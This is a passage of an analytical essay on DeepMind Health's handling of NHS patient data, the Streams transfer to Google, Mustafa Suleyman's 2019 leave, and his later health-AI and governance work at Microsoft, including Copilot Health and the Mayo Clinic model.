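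News of the panel's closure came out at the same time. BIIA's *UK AI group that processes 1.6m NHS patient data also halts independent* reports the company's explanation that the panel was "a governance structure for DeepMind Health as a UK entity" and the unit was now becoming part of a global effort. This is not very convincing, because the reviewers had written in June that their principles should apply across the world, and three new members had only recently been appointed. A panel built around British hospitals might have needed new members or a larger budget to cover a global business, but that did not justify closing it.

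Another explanation emerged later in *The Wall Street Journal*. According to Techzine's summary of the report, the reviewers and DeepMind had disagreed about access to information, whether the panel's recommendations should be binding, and how independent DeepMind was from Google. The last two disputes are easy to believe, given what the panel had published. The dispute over access is more surprising, because in 2017 the reviewers had described DeepMind as very open with them.

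The transfer took another ten months because hospitals had to agree to new contracts. DeepMind confirmed on 18 September 2019 that the health team had joined Google. That month, agreements with Google Health UK replaced the Royal Free's agreements with DeepMind.

### A broken promise or a protected dataset

On the day of the announcement, Powles wrote in a post reproduced by Gizmodo Australia that DeepMind had "repeatedly, unconditionally promised" never to connect people's identifiable health data to Google, and was now doing exactly that. "This isn't transparency, it's trust demolition," she added. In DOTmed's *Google has reabsorbed DeepMind*, she says that the whole app was now a Google product.

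medConfidential pointed to what Suleyman had said in 2016. As Silicon UK's *Google To Take Over Controversial NHS App* quotes him, patient data would never be "linked or associated with Google accounts, products or services". Mallaby takes the other side in *The Infinity Machine*. He argues that the records stayed shielded after the transfer, so the feared harm did not happen.

Both are partly right, because Suleyman's assurance covered two things. The first was that Google would not combine hospital records with what it knew about people from their searches, emails and other activity. The contracts support Mallaby on this point, since they let DeepMind use the data only on the hospitals' instructions. The auditors found that DeepMind complied, and Hassabis and colleagues said the hospitals would continue to make decisions about the data. Powles objected to who would hold the records, and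 she did not point to any case of Google misusing them.

Suleyman had also promised that the data would stay separate from Google's products and services. That stopped being true when Streams moved to Google, because Streams itself became a Google product. DeepMind could have avoided this by promising only what the contracts guaranteed, that nobody would use the records for advertising or any other purpose the hospitals had not approved. Suleyman promised more than that when he needed to reassure the public, and later put his name to the announcement of the transfer that broke the promise.

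The hospitals' power to refuse new contracts was a real safeguard, but patients who had trusted DeepMind because of its distance from Google had no similar choice about the change of owner. Powles and Hodson had warned in 2017 that the promise had little basis in the contract, and the reviewers gave much the same warning five months before the transfer.

Mallaby also criticizes the panel, arguing that its members had an incentive to find fault because praise would have made them look like the company's friends. The 2017 report offers some support for this, as the reviewers wrote that they would not deserve public trust if people saw them as "uncritical cheerleaders". Suleyman had also told them that he wanted criticism.

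Even so, the reports do not read as if the reviewers were trying hard to find fault. The first contained more praise than concern and left out the most damaging question, which is why medConfidential thought it too soft. The reviewers had reasons to be kind, since DeepMind paid for their work and Suleyman controlled appointments. Their sharpest criticism, that Alphabet could overrule DeepMind Health's promises, turned out to be correct. It would have been better for DeepMind to answer the reviewers, whatever their motives.

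### The 2019 leave

On 21 August 2019 Turner and Bergen reported for Bloomberg that DeepMind had placed Suleyman on leave "after controversy over some of the projects he led". He was still head of applied AI, which covered energy and other fields as well as health. A DeepMind spokeswoman said he was "taking time out right now after 10 hectic years" and gave no reason. Suleyman did not reply to the reporters' emails. On Twitter he described the leave as a personal break to recharge and said he looked forward to returning to DeepMind soon.

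Suleyman did not return to DeepMind, and in December 2019 he announced that he was moving to Google, where he became a vice-president working on AI products and policy. Turner and Bergen note that he had already served on an internal Google group that vetted sensitive projects, set up after an uproar over the company's AI contract with the Pentagon. Suleyman presented the move as an exciting new job after a wonderful decade at DeepMind.

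*The Wall Street Journal* gave a different account in January 2021, reporting that DeepMind had taken away most of Suleyman's management duties in late 2019 after staff complained that he had bullied them. DeepMind and Google confirmed in a joint statement that an outside investigation had examined his management style. They said that he had since had professional training and was not managing large teams, and they praised his policy work at Google. Mallaby reports that the outside lawyer who investigated the complaints found misconduct. The lawyer's report is not public, so outsiders cannot check how serious the findings were or how many complaints the lawyer upheld.

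In a statement to the *Journal*, Suleyman said that he accepted feedback that he "drove people too hard" and that his management style had at times not been constructive. He apologised unequivocally to the people affected. This was an admission of poor management, which is narrower than the "bullying" the complainants described. He apologised to staff again in 2022.

The sources still disagree about whether DeepMind forced him out in August or the two sides agreed on a sabbatical. Bloomberg's "placed on leave" suggests that the company decided. The company's and Suleyman's own wording suggests that he did, or at least that he agreed to it. The later disclosures make it hard to believe that he was only resting after ten hard years, but they do not show who proposed the leave, since an executive facing complaints may well agree to step away before anyone orders it.

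### Competing explanations

The complaints are the best documented reason for Suleyman's departure from DeepMind. Both companies confirmed the investigation, Suleyman accepted criticism of his conduct, and the *Journal* reported that he lost his management duties, which fits the complaints. Neither DeepMind nor Suleyman mentioned any of this in 2019, so their statements from that year are a poor guide to why he left.

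His division had also been shrinking. Nine months before his leave, he had lost control of the health team, the largest public project he led. That would have given him less to return to and may have made a job at Google more attractive. But the order of events does not show what caused what. Google had a plausible business reason to take over Streams regardless of any complaints about Suleyman, and Hassabis and colleagues presented the transfer as a success.

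DeepMind's founders also tried for years to win more independence from Google. They discussed a separate legal structure with a public mission, partly because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. Google did not agree. DeepMind told its staff in 2021 that the talks were over, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that May. Suleyman was deeply involved in the effort, which strained DeepMind's relations with Google and his own with Hassabis.

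This may help explain why he and DeepMind parted, but it does not explain the timing well, because the talks continued for more than a year after he left. He also went to work for Google, which was resisting independence, and that would be an odd choice if a quarrel with Google had driven him out. A falling-out with Hassabis fits the move better, though neither man gave that as the reason in 2019.

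There is no good evidence that the Royal Free affair caused the leave. Turner and Bergen put the two side by side, which could easily lead a reader to assume a link, but they quote nobody who says there was one. They also write that Suleyman apologised in 2017, but his post admitted mistakes without apologising to patients. The ICO's ruling was two years old by August 2019, and the regulator had closed the case a month before the leave became public. The affair may have weakened his position inside the company or helped persuade Google to take over the health team, but there is no direct evidence of either. By contrast, DeepMind and Google both confirmed the investigation into how he treated his staff.

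## What Suleyman has said since leaving DeepMind

In January 2022 Suleyman left Google for Greylock, a Silicon Valley venture capital firm, and gave an interview to Reid Hoffman, a partner there and a friend of more than ten years. Greylock's *Welcome, Mustafa Suleyman* includes the transcript. Suleyman twice admits to serious errors in the interview. Neither admission is about patient data, though a reader who knows him mainly from the Royal Free affair could easily think so.

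### The 2022 interview

Hoffman asked about news reports of "an aggressive management style". Suleyman answered that in "sort of 2017, 2018" a couple of colleagues had complained about how he managed people, "and I really screwed up". He said he had been relentless and had unreasonable expectations of what people should deliver and when, which made the environment very rough for some of them. He said he was still very sorry for the hurt. He had been working with a coach for a few years, and the coach had recently interviewed several people who used to report to him at DeepMind.

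His dates are doubtful. Mallaby, in *The Infinity Machine*, places the complaints at the start of 2019, which fits better with Suleyman losing most of his management duties late that year. Suleyman may have been dating the behaviour rather than the complaints, or he may have misremembered. His dates happen to include the year of the ICO's ruling, which makes the quotation even easier to misread.

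DeepMind's founders asked for an ethics and safety board when they sold the company to Google in 2014. Suleyman also admitted that they had made "a lot of mistakes" in how they tried to set it up, and said he was not sure it had been a success. He did not say what the mistakes were, though in the same answer he urged anyone who gets AI governance wrong to tell others as quickly as possible.

On health, Suleyman talked about research into AI that could find cancer in mammograms, detect 50 eye diseases in retinal scans and help with radiotherapy for head and neck cancer. Neither he nor Hoffman mentioned Streams or the Royal Free. Hoffman was welcoming a new colleague and did not ask about them, so the omission is weak evidence of what Suleyman thinks about the affair.

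He came closest to it in a 2022 remark about governance. He said the technology industry had not come close to making AI "feel like it's happening with people" rather than just to them, or to giving them real influence over how it arrives in their lives. He and King had made a similar point about DeepMind Health in July 2017, when they admitted that they had not done enough to let patients challenge and shape its priorities. But in 2022 he described an unsolved problem for a whole industry and did not mention patients or DeepMind Health's later work with them, which its reviewers had praised and which would have been a good example of what he was asking for.

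### *The Coming Wave*

Hoffman and Suleyman later co-founded Inflection AI, which built a chatbot called Pi. In their 2023 book *The Coming Wave*, Suleyman and Bhaskar argued that societies must find ways to contain AI and synthetic biology. 3M's *AI talk*, a blog on health technology, summarises the book's ten-point plan, which includes audits of new technology, companies that combine profit with a social purpose, and openness about failure.

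DeepMind Health had tried a version of each, through its outside reviewers, its proposal to be paid by outcome, and the July 2017 admission. The overlap makes the plan a reasonable standard for judging DeepMind Health, but it does not show that the plan grew out of that experience. The founders' long struggle with Google over DeepMind's independence is at least as likely a source.

In a 2023 interview for the podcast Masters of Scale, Suleyman described DeepMind's work on X-rays and eye disease as a continuation of its first experiments, in which a system learned to draw handwritten digits. Streams used no machine learning, so it does not belong in that history. This is one innocent reason he might omit the app from his account of DeepMind's health achievements, even though it was the product that reached patients.

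### Personal influence and formal rules

Mallaby interviewed Suleyman in 2024 and 2025. By then Suleyman had come to think that the talks with Google over DeepMind's governance had been futile. Mallaby infers that Suleyman now relies more on personal influence than on formal structures, and draws a similar conclusion about Hassabis.

Suleyman's career gives this some support. In March 2024 he joined Microsoft to run Copilot, its AI assistant, as Nadella told staff in *Mustafa Suleyman, DeepMind and Inflection Co-founder, joins Microsoft to lead Copilot* (2024). He now also leads Microsoft's team working on superintelligence, meaning AI that goes far beyond human ability. He took both jobs without the kind of legal separation from Microsoft that he had once sought from Google.

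His recent writing fits Mallaby's inference less well. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) argues for powerful AI that stays under human control and is often limited to a single field, such as medicine. He worries that developers who ignore safety may move faster, and thinks companies and governments will have to coordinate to prevent this. He writes that "accountability and oversight are to be welcomed when the stakes are this high."

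In September 2026 Microsoft AI followed this with a draft code of conduct for its models. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) describes a 37-page draft meant to guide development from 2027. Suleyman called the draft a constitution of sorts for future models, according to *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (Reuters, 2026). *Microsoft AI opens review on Humanist AI Code of Conduct* (Daws, 2026) reports that Microsoft also asked the public to comment on it.

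Suleyman has not given up on written rules, so Mallaby's inference is too strong if it means that he has. But a code that Microsoft writes for itself falls far short of the independence that DeepMind's founders wanted. In the 2025 essay, Suleyman welcomes oversight but does not propose any body that could overrule Microsoft. Mallaby may well be right on the narrower question of who should have power over the company that employs Suleyman.

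Suleyman went a little further in *Microsoft AI chief* (Herrera, 2026), an interview published the day the draft came out. He called for AI companies to tell "responsible third parties" how capable their models are. Two days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had promised independent evaluators permanent, employee-level access to the company. Suleyman said that AI labs had floated this idea for years, but that before it could happen, somebody had to find a neutral third party, work out what the evaluators would do in practice, decide when they would start, and settle the details with regulators.

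These are real difficulties, and Suleyman had direct experience of the first two from setting up DeepMind Health's review panel, which he and King called "a very unusual process for a tech company". The panel could not make DeepMind act on its advice, and DeepMind could close it. The obstacles Herrera reports include neither problem, though an evaluator inside an AI company would face both.

Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) describes Hassabis's plan for a stronger institution, a standards body modelled on the one that polices Wall Street brokers, with a majority of independent board members. AI companies would at first submit models for testing voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. Axios' *Google DeepMind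 CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reports that three weeks later Hassabis gave up day-to-day leadership of Google DeepMind to become Alphabet's chief scientist. His move illustrates the risk of relying on a leader's personal influence. DeepMind Health's reviewers had warned in 2018 that the division's promises might not survive a new chief executive.

### The health team at Microsoft

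Semafor's *Microsoft’s growing AI health ambitions* (2024) reports that in December 2024 Suleyman hired several Google DeepMind staff for a new consumer health unit. According to Windows Central, Dominic King, who had run DeepMind Health with Suleyman, became a vice-president and helped lead the unit. Neowin adds that the unit was based in London and that three other DeepMind alumni joined, including Christopher Kelly, a research scientist and intensive care doctor for newborns.

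In the Royal Free dispute, King co-wrote the 2017 admission and signed the letter attacking Powles and Hodson's paper. In evidence to the UK Parliament while he was at DeepMind, he described his job as making sure that clinicians and patients led all its health projects. CentrumXP's *Nowy dzial opieki zdrowotnej w Microsoft AI*, a Polish report on the hires, mentioned the controversy over DeepMind's NHS agreements, but the reporter made that connection, not Suleyman.

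The new team's first big result was in diagnosis. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) reported that a Microsoft system correctly diagnosed up to 85% of difficult published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, more than four times the rate of a group of experienced doctors. In his 2025 essay, Suleyman cited this as progress towards "medical superintelligence" and wrote that solving the problem had been his passion for as long as he had worked in AI. The essay does not mention DeepMind Health, and its account is simpler than the one he gave in 2017, in which DeepMind looked at several other fields before choosing health.

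### Consent in Copilot Health

Microsoft launched Copilot Health in March 2026, initially through a waiting list for US adults. *Introducing Copilot Health* (Gross, Hames and colleagues, 2026), which King and Kelly co-wrote, describes how users can connect their records from more than 50,000 American hospitals and other providers, laboratory results, and data from devices such as fitness trackers. The software then looks for patterns and helps users prepare for appointments. Microsoft promises to keep this information separate from the rest of Copilot, to let users delete it or disconnect a source at any time, and not to train models on it.

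The biggest difference from the Royal Free project is that Copilot Health has only the records a user chooses to connect, whereas the trust shared patients' records without telling them. This addresses the complaint shared by Caldicott, the ICO and the critics, but it doesn't show that Suleyman designed the product in response to them, since users have to sign up for a consumer app and it can hardly work any other way. The launch post does not mention the Royal Free. Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI, which launched a rival product in January, makes the same promise about training.

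Patients who choose to share their data may also have less legal protection. HIPAA, the main American law on the privacy of medical records, binds hospitals, insurers and their contractors, but generally not an app to which patients send their own data. TechYes' *Microsoft copilot health launch* reports that Microsoft had no version of Copilot Health that complied with HIPAA, while some competitors offered compliant products. King replied that HIPAA was "not required for a direct-consumer experience like this". He is probably right about the law, but users then have to depend more on Microsoft's own promises. The law firm Epstein Becker Green expects a mix of state and federal privacy laws, AI laws, contract terms and court-made law to govern such products. The firm thinks a version that could book appointments or request prescriptions by itself would raise further questions about oversight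 and liability.

In Axios' *Microsoft previews Copilot Health AI tool* (2026), Suleyman says that Copilot Health would be "the most important application of AI, full stop", and that people could trust Microsoft because it was "old and wise, stable and committed for the very long term". In 2017 he and King wrote that they had underestimated the fears a well-known technology company would raise. Microsoft does have long experience with sensitive data, but DeepMind Health's promise to keep patient data apart from Google's products failed because of a corporate reorganisation, and a company's age does not protect against that.

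Microsoft has some outside checks on Copilot Health. An independent auditor certified its management of the AI behind the product, and more than 230 doctors from at least 24 countries advise on it. Gross and colleagues say the doctors contribute expertise and safety feedback, but do not mention the panel publishing reports, which was the main job of DeepMind's reviewers.

### The Mayo Clinic model

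In June 2026 Suleyman announced that Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, would jointly build an AI model for health care. Unlike Copilot Health, this project uses patients' records to develop AI. Mayo Clinic is contributing clinical data with patients' identities removed, including information about the same patients over time. Its chief executive, Gianrico Farrugia, said in Fierce Healthcare's *Microsoft, Mayo Clinic plan to build frontier AI model for healthcare* that Mayo had started the platform behind this data seven years earlier.

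DeepMind's abandoned plan for an AI kidney alert was similar but smaller. Streams needed identifiable records because doctors had to know which patients to treat. The Mayo model therefore raises a different question from the one the ICO decided. Removing names reduces the privacy risk, but patients may still care what a technology company does with their medical histories.

The hospital has a stronger position this time. Mayo will own the model and use it first in its own hospitals, and Microsoft will offer it to other organisations once they have validated it. Streams, by contrast, ended up as a Google product. Microsoft AI's *Our values in operation* predicts that the Mayo model will also improve Copilot Health, which Microsoft has opened to paying Microsoft 365 subscribers in the United States.

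Both Microsoft pages present Mayo's ownership as a sign of commitment to patient trust. Neither page's description of the collaboration explains whether Mayo's patients have been told about it or can keep their records out.
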